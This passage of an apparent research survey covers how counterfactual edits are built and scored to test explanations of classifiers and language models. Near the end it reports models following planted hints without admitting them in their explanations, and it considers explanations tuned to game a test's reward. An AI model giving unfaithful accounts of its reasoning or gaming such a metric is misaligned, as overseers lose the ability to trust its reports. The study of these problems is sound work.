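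In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and help developers train it. They asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, but it also corrected typing errors. In one test, they added errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how beginning with a vowel affected the score. The true effect should be about zero.

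One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that beginning with a vowel costs 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the vowel. The new version, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6. If R is the score, y the original, y′ the rewrite and y″ the rewrite of the rewrite, the two estimates are

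single rewrite: R(y) − R(y′) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double rewrite: R(y″) − R(y′) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The remedy works because GPT-4o corrects errors whichever way it changes the attribute, so the corrections cancel out. Reber and colleagues' proof assumes that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score separately from the attribute. The genre edit is likely to break the first assumption, because rewriting towards romance may make the tone warmer and rewriting towards horror may make it darker. A second rewrite would restore the darker tone along with the horror, so the effects of genre and tone would remain mixed. Side effects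 also cancel only on average, so the remedy cannot show that any single edit is free of them.

Another remedy is to check the features that should have stayed the same. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with reviews that judge several aspects of a product or service. It scores whether an edit reversed the opinion on the target aspect, whether the opinions on all other aspects stayed the same, and whether both conditions held. The joint score matters because the separate scores can overstate the quality of the edits. If 80% of edits pass each check, anywhere from 60% to 80% could pass both.

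### Inputs the model could plausibly meet

One of the older programs that Howard and colleagues examined deleted "worst" from "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game", leaving "The motorcycle is the part in the game". A classifier has to label this sentence, but we learn little from that label about how the classifier handles real reviews. Similarly, *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* counts contradictory descriptions, such as "poor and smooth" for the same aspect.

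Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words) t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

*iFlip* calculates perplexity with GPT-2. Howard and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-J, and found a perplexity of 65.6 for edits that replaced words with their opposites, compared with 19.3 for edits by Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers. But text that a model wrote with hardly any reference to the original review scored 4.6. That text is unlikely to be more natural than people's edits, so its lower perplexity probably reflects more predictable wording. Perplexity can help find broken sentences, but a person should judge whether the remaining ones are realistic.

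Fluent text can also be implausible. If a review describes a haunted house and a lot of blood, replacing "horror" with "romantic" keeps it grammatical, but the genre no longer fits the plot. Rewriting those details as well makes the review more believable, but the extra changes could also affect the model's output.

### Why "minimal" has no neutral definition

Asking for the smallest possible edit does not settle this conflict, because there are several ways to measure size. Consider two edits of the sentence "The plot is not dull":

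- "The plot is dull" removes one word and reverses the meaning.
- "The story never bores" changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning.

The first edit is smaller by word distance but changes the meaning more than the second does. An expert would choose the first to test opinion, but might choose the second to test whether the classifier depends on particular words.

Published measures differ in the same way. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* counts changed tokens. *iFlip* takes the cosine of the angle between the two texts' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), so texts with similar embeddings score close to 1. This is a problem for contrast items because changing the intended feature usually changes the meaning, and the score penalises that change along with any accidental ones.

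Howard and colleagues applied three measures to several collections of edits. Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. BLEU measures shared words and short phrases, and MoverScore uses embeddings to compare the meanings of words. A small edit has a low Levenshtein distance but high scores on the other two.

| How the edits were made | Levenshtein distance | BLEU | MoverScore |
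|---|---|---|---|
| Program that deletes or replaces words | 8 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Program that replaces words with opposites | 13 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Crowd workers | 20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, keeping a longer opening | 48 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, keeping only the first word | 89 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The crowd workers made larger edits than the program that replaces words with opposites when measured by Levenshtein distance, but smaller edits when measured by BLEU and MoverScore. The program also removed punctuation and capital letters in Howard and colleagues' examples, which may partly explain why the measures give different results.

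*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calculates edit distance only for edits that produced the intended output. A method that succeeds only when a tiny change is enough will therefore have a low average distance, so researchers should also report how many edits failed.

### Small edits or natural ones

The main argument for small edits is that they leave fewer possible reasons for a change in output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* adds that an edit that keeps a question's wording but changes the model's answer is especially informative, because it tests the decision boundary. The observer also has to think about the edited feature, because little else has changed.

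Howard and colleagues argue that edits should be looser, because small ones are often simplistic and unrealistic, and larger ones are more likely to achieve the desired sentiment. Their program picks out the content of a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by matching phrases to a database of concepts. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the target sentiment then writes a new sentence, while a search procedure favours wordings that include the selected content. The program rewrote the motorcycle sentence as "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer."

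They wrote these edits mainly as training data. A classifier trained with them scored 90.9% on Gardner and colleagues' IMDb contrast sets, compared with 86.9% without edits and 89.7% with the best of the older programs. Training with the crowd workers' edits gave 95.2%. On Amazon product reviews, the looser edits gave 92.2% and the crowd workers' edits gave 92.0%.

These results do not show that loose edits make good test items. Training can tolerate some edits with wrong labels or irrelevant changes, but in a test, each such edit can make an explanation look right or wrong for the wrong reason. The motorcycle edit reverses the sentiment but also turns a game into a film. Howard and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on unchecked edits for evaluation. Even in training, their closer edits led to better results on the contrast sets than their looser ones (89.3% against 88.4%).

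When testing an explanation, it makes sense to start with the smallest edit that changes the feature throughout the text and still leaves something a person might write. In the haunted-house review, that means changing the haunted house as well as the word "horror", even though a one-word edit would be smaller by every measure.

### How automatic generators work and fail

Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can choose one of eight types of edit, such as negation or deletion, and mark where the change should go. Polyjuice can turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" or "It is scary for kids". A filter removes results that are much less probable than the original under GPT-2.

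People rated 76% to 86% of Polyjuice's outputs, depending on the dataset, as likely to have been written by a native speaker. Some outputs are plainly broken, and *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports stray placeholders such as "BLANK" and "EMPTY" in them. Wu and colleagues warn that Polyjuice can miss complex changes that depend on context, and that in some contexts it slightly favours negative words over positive ones.

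Polyjuice generates edits without targeting a particular label, so people still have to supply the correct one. For inference pairs, labelling took about 36 seconds per example, including quality checks, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers had taken about two minutes to write one by hand. To build contrast sets, Wu and colleagues discarded the 40% to 63% of edits that kept the original label, but a test of an explanation could use many of these.

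*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) removes people from the process, using a method much like MiCE's. The program hides the words that most affect a classifier's output, and the language model T5 fills the gaps to suit a new label. The program keeps the edit if the same classifier then gives it that label. Unlike MiCE, which only has to change the classifier's output, AutoCAD is meant to change the correct label.

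AutoCAD changed the hypothesis "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses", which contradicts the premise that a group of men are riding bicycles in a line. But the words it hid overlapped only partly with those that people had marked as decisive, scoring 0.46, where 1 is complete agreement.

The process could go wrong if the classifier relies on genre. In "A dull horror film with a tired plot", AutoCAD would hide "horror". T5 might fill the gap with "romantic", and the classifier would then accept the edited review as positive, although the film is still dull. Wen and colleagues recognise that their classifier may have learned spurious cues, so they use only originals that it labels correctly. This would not help here, because the classifier labels the original correctly for the wrong reason. The edit might reveal that genre matters to the classifier, but the edit's gold label would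 be wrong.

Newer language models write more fluent edits and follow more detailed instructions, but they have the same kinds of failures, such as GPT-4o's unrequested corrections and the disagreements that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs human oversight.

### How much the output varies by itself

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a difference between two prompts may be chance. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p₁ of responses to the original and p₂ of responses to the edited version, with n responses to each. The approximate 95% margin on the difference is

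margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 30 responses to each prompt and both rates near 50%, this gives

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/30) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60% would therefore be too small to distinguish from chance. The margin shrinks when the rates are close to 0 or 100%, and halving it takes four times as many responses.

| Responses to each prompt | Margin if both rates are near 50% | Margin if both rates are near 10% |
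|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points | 26 points |
| 30 | 25 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 800 | 5 points | 3 points |

Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt. Renaming "max" and "min" lowered Gemma's error rate by 83 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

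The upper threshold protects well against chance, but the lower one protects less well. If an edit raises the true rate from 35% to 65%, 30 responses to each prompt still have about an 11% chance of showing a rise of 15 points or less. The test would then penalise an observer who correctly expected a substantial change.

Trying many edits makes a false alarm more likely. If ten edits have no effect and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who picks the edit with the largest apparent effect should collect new responses before using it as a test item.

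### Control edits and repeated edits

A typical classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so it has no sampling noise, but it may still react to trivial changes in wording, as language models do. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that changed the name of a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt, and they use filters to remove such unstable behaviour. Collecting more responses to the same two prompts cannot show whether the edited feature or the rewording caused a difference.

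Control edits can help show whether a model responds to the feature an explanation cites or to any change in the text. They change the text but not the feature, so the explanation predicts that the output will stay the same. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses them to test language models that review research papers. Some edits damage a paper's reasoning, for example by altering a finding or a conclusion. The controls change active sentences to passive ones, switch from American to British spelling or add minor language errors. A reviewer that assesses reasoning should react much more to the damaged reasoning than to the controls.

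Suppose the film-review classifier's output changes on 18 of 40 genre edits (45%) and 12 of 40 paraphrases (30%). The genre edits alone would look like strong evidence that genre matters, but the difference between the two rates is only 15 points. Treating the two groups as separate samples gives a margin of error of 21 points, so these results don't show that genre has an effect beyond that of rewording.

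A control should match the test edit in size and method. If GPT-4o wrote the genre edits and corrected errors along the way, it should write the paraphrases too. The second rewrite in Reber and colleagues' method also provides a control, because the original and the rewrite of the rewrite share an attribute. In the vowel example, the 2-point difference between them came entirely from side effects.

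People may disagree about whether an edit is harmless. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of those to findings. One ambiguous case was inserting the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just emphasis. A researcher should settle such cases before running the model, because knowing the result may sway how they classify the edit.

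Repeated edits change the same feature in different ways. One version of a horror review might call the film "romantic", another might call it "a love story", and a third might describe a couple who meet on a train. Each version has its own side effects, so if the output changes in all three, genre is a more likely reason than any one word or detail. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instead takes edits that changed a model's answer in more than 80% of runs or fewer than 20%, then asks a language model to write a very similar version with the opposite result. When this succeeds, the first edit's result depended on a detail that its description may not mention.

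The wording of an edit can greatly affect the result. Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to add negations to sentence pairs that a RoBERTa model had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the model's answer to "contradiction" in about 43% of cases, while replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so in 92.8%. The explanation "negation makes the model answer 'contradiction'" would look accurate to a researcher who tried only "no", even though it fails in more than half of the cases with "not" or "n't".

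## What a set of edits covers and what it leaves out

Checking edits one at a time cannot show whether they make a good set. Suppose a researcher writes 40 edits of film reviews, and each one reverses the reviewer's opinion, reads naturally and gets a stable output from the classifier. If the star rating always changes too, the set cannot show whether the classifier relies on the words or the rating. An explanation could predict all 40 outputs correctly and still be wrong about whether the classifier uses the rating.

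### Features that nobody edits

Editors change what they notice, which in a film review is mostly the verdict. When Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers made negative reviews positive, they most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best". They left words such as "horror", "romantic" and "script" alone. This helps in training, but it also keeps the genre the same in every pair.

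The explanations "opinion decides" and "opinion decides, except that mixed reviews of horror films come out negative" lead to the same prediction for every review with a clear verdict. If the editors only turn clear praise into clear criticism or the reverse, the test provides no evidence for or against the claim about horror films.

Some features usually change together, such as a review's opinion and its star rating. To separate them, the set needs some edits that change only one, even though the resulting review contradicts itself.

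A type of edit can also be present but too rare to affect the score much. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses grammatical rules to sort the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit. It counts 2,760 examples in which the editor replaced a short phrase but only 200 in which they changed a negation. In a test with these proportions, an explanation could be wrong about every negation and lose only about 3 percentage points.

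To reduce gaps in what the edits cover, researchers can start by listing phenomena before editing, as Gardner and colleagues do. For a test of explanations, the list should also include every feature that a rival explanation names. Researchers can then write a similar number of edits for each feature, change some features separately and others together, and report a score for each type of edit as well as an average.

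Using several editors also helps, since two workers who revised the same review often changed different places. But adding editors only reduces the effect of habits that differ from person to person, so it will not help if they all overlook genre, for example. Joshi and He suggest having a program hide different parts of a text and fill the gaps while people supply the labels, so that the choice of what to change does not depend on what people notice.

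Researchers can also repeat a test with a different selection of items. Mayne and colleagues varied the maximum Hamming distance, the number of features that may differ between the original question and the changed one, and drew the same conclusions about whether explanations helped. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on one limit, but changing the limit does not add features that were missing from all the questions.

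### Evidence from training

Most of the evidence on narrow editing comes from experiments that train models on revised data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of sentence pairs:

- 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' data, of which about 1,700 were originals and the rest revisions;
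- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs;
- the 1,700 originals alone.

They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from more varied sources. Training with the revised data gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On test pairs designed to mislead models that associate negation with contradiction, it gave worse results than either alternative.

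One possible reason is that small edits repeat most of the original text. The revised set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues also found that adding the revisions to the originals roughly doubled the number of these sequences. This suggests that the improvement over the originals alone could come from more varied text, regardless of what the model learned about causes from the edits.

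Joshi and He explain this more specifically with an example whose premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two children" to "three children". If all the edits change the verb, the number word appears equally often with both labels, just as a genre word does in the revised reviews. A model trained on these pairs learns to ignore numbers, even though they can determine the correct label.

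They worked this out for a simple linear model with two kinds of features. Robust features keep the same relation to the label in new data, while spurious ones do not. In the version they analyse, both kinds have a total strength of 1, and the squared strengths of the separate robust features add up to that total. Let q be the part that belongs to the features the editors change. Training with edits then gives a larger error than training without them if

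q < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767

where the error measures how far the model departs from one that uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. So in this model, editing two thirds of the useful signal is worse than editing nothing. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, and nobody can measure q for real text, but the calculation shows how correct edits can teach a model the wrong lesson.

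Joshi and He then tested the idea with RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, either ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 originals plus edits of one type. The table gives accuracy on test sets that each contain one type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
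| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points and lowered it on negation by 14. Standard deviations between training runs were up to about 5 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

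Narrow edits sometimes helped. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where Joshi and He replaced only part of the training data, word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit they tested.

### The case for revised data

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the fullest defence of the method. They wrote before Joshi and He and do not discuss Huang and colleagues' results, so their paper is not a direct reply to either. Their argument also starts from a linear model, with a hidden common cause z:

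x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here x₁ is a feature that causes the label y, x₂ is a spurious one, and the u terms are independent random variation. In the film example, z could be a studio's budget, x₁ the film's quality as the review describes it, x₂ the genre, and y the verdict. A regression on exact values of x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight 0.

If the measurement of x₁ contains errors, x₂ becomes useful as a second source of information about z. For example, when a, b, c and all the variances equal 1, including that of the measurement error, the regression weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect. Revising the text changes x₁ independently of z, which breaks the link between genre and verdict, so genre no longer helps the network predict the verdict.

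To test whether the crowd workers had edited the causal features, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random words. In one condition they replaced the words the workers had edited, and in the other they replaced the rest. For each condition, the table gives the approximate change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they had replaced all the words in that condition.

| Words replaced | Linear classifier, IMDb | Linear classifier, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
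|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

In reviews from Yelp, a site that covers restaurants and other businesses, the edited words mattered much more than the unedited ones. Words selected by automatic methods did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the workers had identified something those methods missed. But BERT also lost 13.6 points on Yelp when random words replaced the unedited ones. Some useful features may therefore lie outside the edits, as we would expect from Joshi and He's argument, although the random words also made the reviews less like real text.

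The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. For sentiment, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues found that BERT trained on 3,400 original and revised reviews was more accurate than BERT trained on 3,400 originals, with 83.3% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews and 86.6% against 84.3% on Yelp reviews. Huang and colleagues found no such advantage for inference. A likely reason is that the label of most film reviews depends on expressions of opinion, many of which the workers changed, while an inference label can depend on a number, a verb, a place or almost anything else.

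The amount of edited data may also matter. *CREST* (2023) describes a program that generates edits of IMDb reviews. Adding edits equal to 4% of the full dataset improved accuracy on reviews from other sources. Accuracy began to fall at 85% but rose again with edits for the entire training set, so fewer edits are not always better.

### What the training results imply for tests

A set of edits can be useful for testing a model even if it is poor training data. If a training set leaves out number words, the model may learn to ignore them. A test set with the same gap provides no evidence about number words, but its results for verbs remain valid. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited examples for testing, and cite Gardner and colleagues' expert-written sets as a success.

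Which model or explanation looks better can depend on the type of edit. In Joshi and He's results, the model trained on insertions scored higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs when tested on insertions (79.3% to 74.9%), but lower when tested on negations (55.0% to 69.3%). Each result is accurate for the edits tested, but a researcher who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other type of edit.

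An explanation's average score depends on how many edits of each type the researchers wrote. Suppose "numbers decide" correctly predicts a model's output on 9 of 10 edits to numbers and 3 of 10 edits to verbs, while "verbs decide" correctly predicts 3 of 10 edits to numbers and 9 of 10 edits to verbs. Each explanation scores 60% on the full set. If the set had 18 edits to numbers and 2 to verbs, the expected scores would be 84% for "numbers decide" and 36% for "verbs decide".

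### When edits remove a cue and when they create one

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) examines how editing changes the association between a single word and the correct label. It studies tasks in which no single word should reveal the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review, so the paper treats every association between a single word and the label as spurious. This is a strong assumption, since "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but it suits a test of whether a model understands the whole text.

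Their model of how a biased dataset arises is simple. A writer thinks of an example from a balanced collection, where half the texts containing a given word are positive. If the example contains the word and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the texts with the word that remain, the share of positive ones is

1 / (2 − r)

For "romantic" with r = 0.5, this share is 67%. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not lower it and only makes the association easier to detect, because even a small departure from 50% becomes statistically significant once the word has appeared often enough.

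Now suppose editors revise randomly chosen reviews. Among the edited reviews that contain the word, let s be the probability that the edit changed the label and e the probability that the edit inserted the word. If these are independent of each other and of the text's other features, the share of positive reviews becomes

[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r)

This equals one half in three cases: the original data had no bias (r = 0), the edit inserted the word in every edited review that contains it (e = 1), or half the edits changed the label (s = ½). The first case needs no remedy and the second is impractical for real text. *Competency Problems* therefore recommends that about half the edits change the label.

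If every edit leaves "romantic" in place, e is 0, and with r = 0.5 the result depends on s as follows.

| Edits that change the label | Edited reviews with "romantic" that are positive |
|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| half | 50% |
| all | 33% |

When every edit changes the label, the association between genre and label reverses instead of disappearing, which is why Kaushik and colleagues trained on the originals and revisions together. If 67% of the original reviews of romantic films are positive, 33% of the revised ones are, and an equal mix of the two is 50% positive. But a test that contains only the revised reviews favours a model that predicts bad reviews for romantic films.

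The two kinds of edit also appear in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. For BoolQ, the median share of label changes per word was 0.43, and *Competency Problems* finds that almost no words in the edited questions still had a significant association with an answer. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and the associations looked about as strong overall in the edited reviews as in the originals.

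Edits can also create a cue. Suppose a task with two labels has 100 sentence pairs, and 10 of them contain "not", of which 5 are contradictions. Editors then write contradictory versions of 40 pairs without "not", inserting "not" in 20 of them. In the combined data, 25 of the 30 pairs with "not" are contradictions, or 83%. Each edit is correct, but together they make "not" a good predictor of the label. The formula does not cover this case, because the word the editors insert depends on the label they want.

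Joshi and He found this problem in the revised SNLI data. Hypotheses with a negation were already more likely to be contradictions in the original pairs, and the revisions strengthened this association. They tested models on pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Models trained with the revisions scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

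*Competency Problems* acknowledges that human editing cannot meet its independence assumptions, and offers its result as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, whichever features they edit, and researchers should keep track of this as the set grows. To test explanations, researchers should also count how often each pair of features changes together. If nearly every edit to genre also changes the opinion, the set cannot separate their effects, even if the labels are balanced.

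### Traces left by editors

Kaushik and colleagues were concerned that a classifier might learn to recognise revised text and treat it differently, so they trained several models to tell original reviews from revised ones. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, and two simpler classifiers 67.4% and 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On the inference pairs, always answering "revised" would be right 66.7% of the time, and BERT scored close to that, at 64.8% and 69.7%.

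Editing left traces that these models could detect in the reviews, but few in the sentence pairs. The experiment does not identify the traces or show that a sentiment classifier uses them. The traces could be words that workers often inserted, such as "great" and "best", or plot descriptions that fit poorly with the new verdict.

There is some indirect evidence that a shared editing style can improve scores. Howard and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers' revisions may have been the best training data for tests written by people because the revisions and the tests resemble each other. If so, part of the higher score reflects the model's familiarity with how people edit.

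The tested model may respond to traces of editing, so that its behaviour wrongly counts for or against the explanation. For example, a classifier trained on many revised reviews might use signs of editing to choose a label, while the explanation refers only to opinion. Researchers can check for this by repeating Kaushik and colleagues' experiment on their own items. If a classifier easily distinguishes the edits from the originals, they can have the same editors write control edits that leave the tested feature unchanged, so that items with and without the change carry similar traces. *Competency Problems* also suggests using different procedures to produce training and test data.

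### Writing edits while watching the model's outputs

Gardner and colleagues expect bias when editors see a model's outputs. This bias can also exaggerate the effect of the feature that an explanation names.

Suppose that changing the genre of a review changes the classifier's output 30% of the time. An editor tries up to three wordings for each review and stops at the first that changes the output. If the attempts are independent, the share of reviews with a changed output will be

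1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If an editor tries several ways of changing a text's genre and stops at the first wording that changes the model's output, the explanation "genre usually decides" will look correct even if genre usually makes no difference. An editor who wanted to discredit the explanation could make it look wrong by stopping at the first wording that doesn't change the output.

Researchers should write all the edits and decide which to include before running the model on any of them. If an editor wrote three versions of a review, the test should include all three. It should exclude early edits that researchers used to explore the model. If a test needs equal numbers of edits that change the output and edits that don't, researchers can sample at random from each group in the finished list, but they should report the groups' original sizes.

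### Writing edits to suit the explanation

Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions based on the explanation being tested. This gives observers relevant questions, but what the test covers then depends on the explanation.

Suppose a classifier returns "negative" for every horror film and follows the reviewer's opinion for all other films. It labels "A gripping romantic film with a clever plot" positive, and the explanation is that the reviewer praises the film. A program that writes edits from this explanation will replace the praise with criticism. On ten such edits, the classifier switches to "negative" every time, as the explanation predicts. Ten more edits keep the praise but change the genre to horror. The classifier again switches to "negative" every time, but the explanation predicts "positive". The explanation's score falls from 100% on the first ten edits to 50%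 on all twenty. The program would have had no reason to write the second ten, because the explanation doesn't mention genre.

Writing edits without seeing the explanation does not solve the problem by itself. Chen and colleagues compared their method with Polyjuice, which works this way. Observers could infer an answer to a similar share of each method's questions, but Polyjuice's were much less varied. Their generality was 0.34 by the word-overlap measure, compared with 0.66 for the questions that language models wrote from the explanations. Variety does not guarantee coverage either, since a hundred varied questions about praise would not reveal the role of genre.

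A better approach is to collect edits from several sources, including each rival explanation and a list the researchers drew up beforehand, and to score every explanation on all the edits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which questions the models wrote. They argue that a model's users and developers should decide which kinds of input matter to them.

### Dropping items that the observer cannot judge

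Chen and colleagues' precision measure leaves out the "cannot tell" questions, which can favour explanations that contain very little information. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be.

On StrategyQA, observers could infer an answer to 58.7% of the questions, with an average precision of 79.8%, so they were right on about 47% of all the questions. If they had been forced to answer the rest, their overall accuracy could have ranged from 47%, with every added answer wrong, to 88%, with every one right. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random on those questions would have given about 67%. On the task of choosing the preferred reply, observers could judge 78.5% of the items, with a precision of 89.0%, so the range is narrower, from 70% to 91%.

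Requiring observers to make a prediction for every item removes this uncertainty. If researchers allow "cannot tell", they should report how often observers used it and give the range as well as the precision. Comparisons of two explanations should use the same items and count abstentions as results, since observers given one explanation may abstain on exactly the items that observers given the other get wrong.

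### Tuning explanations to a known type of edit

Once a test has a score, developers can train models to raise it. Because a language model can stand in for the human observer, Chen and colleagues themselves suggest using the test's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher reward.

If the test always changes the genre, a model could learn to mention only genre in its explanations. Its score would rise even if its explanations became worse at predicting what happens when other features change. Joshi and He found a similar effect in a study that was not about explanations, where the model trained on insertions improved on insertions and got worse on negations.

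The obvious safeguard is to keep some types of edit out of the tuning and use them only for the final test. New examples of the same type are not enough, because an explanation tuned to genre edits will also do well on new genre edits. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes a stricter version. Developers would train a model on only one form of explanation, such as edits it predicts would change its answer, then check whether other forms also become more faithful, such as lists of important words or versions of the text with those words hidden. Improvement across all the forms would be stronger evidence that the model had become better at explaining itself in general.

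### Edits that the model has already seen

Kaushik and colleagues' revised data is public, and researchers have used it for training. *PairCFR* (2024), for example, trains models on parts of the IMDb and SNLI collections, which together contain 4,706 originals and 11,504 revisions. It keeps separate portions for testing, but another developer could train on everything. Companies could also collect the revisions from the internet when they gather text for language models, although research that deliberately trains on the revisions doesn't show that this has happened.

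A model that has seen a revised review and its label might repeat the label from memory. An explanation that correctly describes how the model handles new reviews would then fail on that review, while the explanation "opinion decides" would be scored as correct whenever the remembered label was correct. Researchers can avoid this by writing new edits and keeping them private until the test is over. They can also check whether the explanation does equally well on public edits.

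## Tests of the explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can explain its own answer by writing out its reasoning beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation. Such a self-explanation may help an observer predict the model's other answers because the model has self-knowledge, meaning information about how it reaches its answers that outsiders lack, or simply because it wrote a useful description that any capable writer could have produced. Suppose a language model labels a film review negative and explains that the plot is tired. Another model that saw only the review and the label might have given the same explanation, which would have helped the observer just as much.

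An ordinary prediction test cannot distinguish between these. That requires a second comparison, with explanations from another source, which only some of the studies below included.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a cue such as "I think the answer is B". The two prompts are the simplest kind of contrast pair, and both have the same gold label. If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, the cue is the likely cause, so a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the method well known by showing that models could follow such cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

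In a hint test, researchers plant the cause of the model's answer, so they know what a correct explanation must contain. But a question is informative only if the hint changes the answer. If that happens on 30% of 1,000 questions, researchers have 300 explanations to check, and if it happens on 1%, they have 10. Newer models increasingly resist such hints, which leads to what Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

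A failed hint test shows that an explanation left out a cause. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model could mention every cue in the prompt, including those that had no effect on its answer. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the model cites the cue as a reason when its answer is the same with and without it. Even a correct mention is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone reading the prompt could guess that the cue mattered.

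### Real records in place of edited ones

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would still work on models that ignore hints. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets describe people by a short list of features, and the model must make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave the company. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a driverless car must kill one group or another. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, each pair consisting of an original and a changed version.

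For the six datasets about people, the changed question is another real record that differs from the original in at most two features. The researchers chose this method because features are correlated in real life, so editing one can produce an impossible person. When they tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into one in her thirties who had still gone through menopause after the age of 40. Real records avoid this problem, but when two features differ and the model's answer changes, nobody can tell which feature was responsible. That matters little for scoring predictions, but it makes a failed prediction harder to diagnose.

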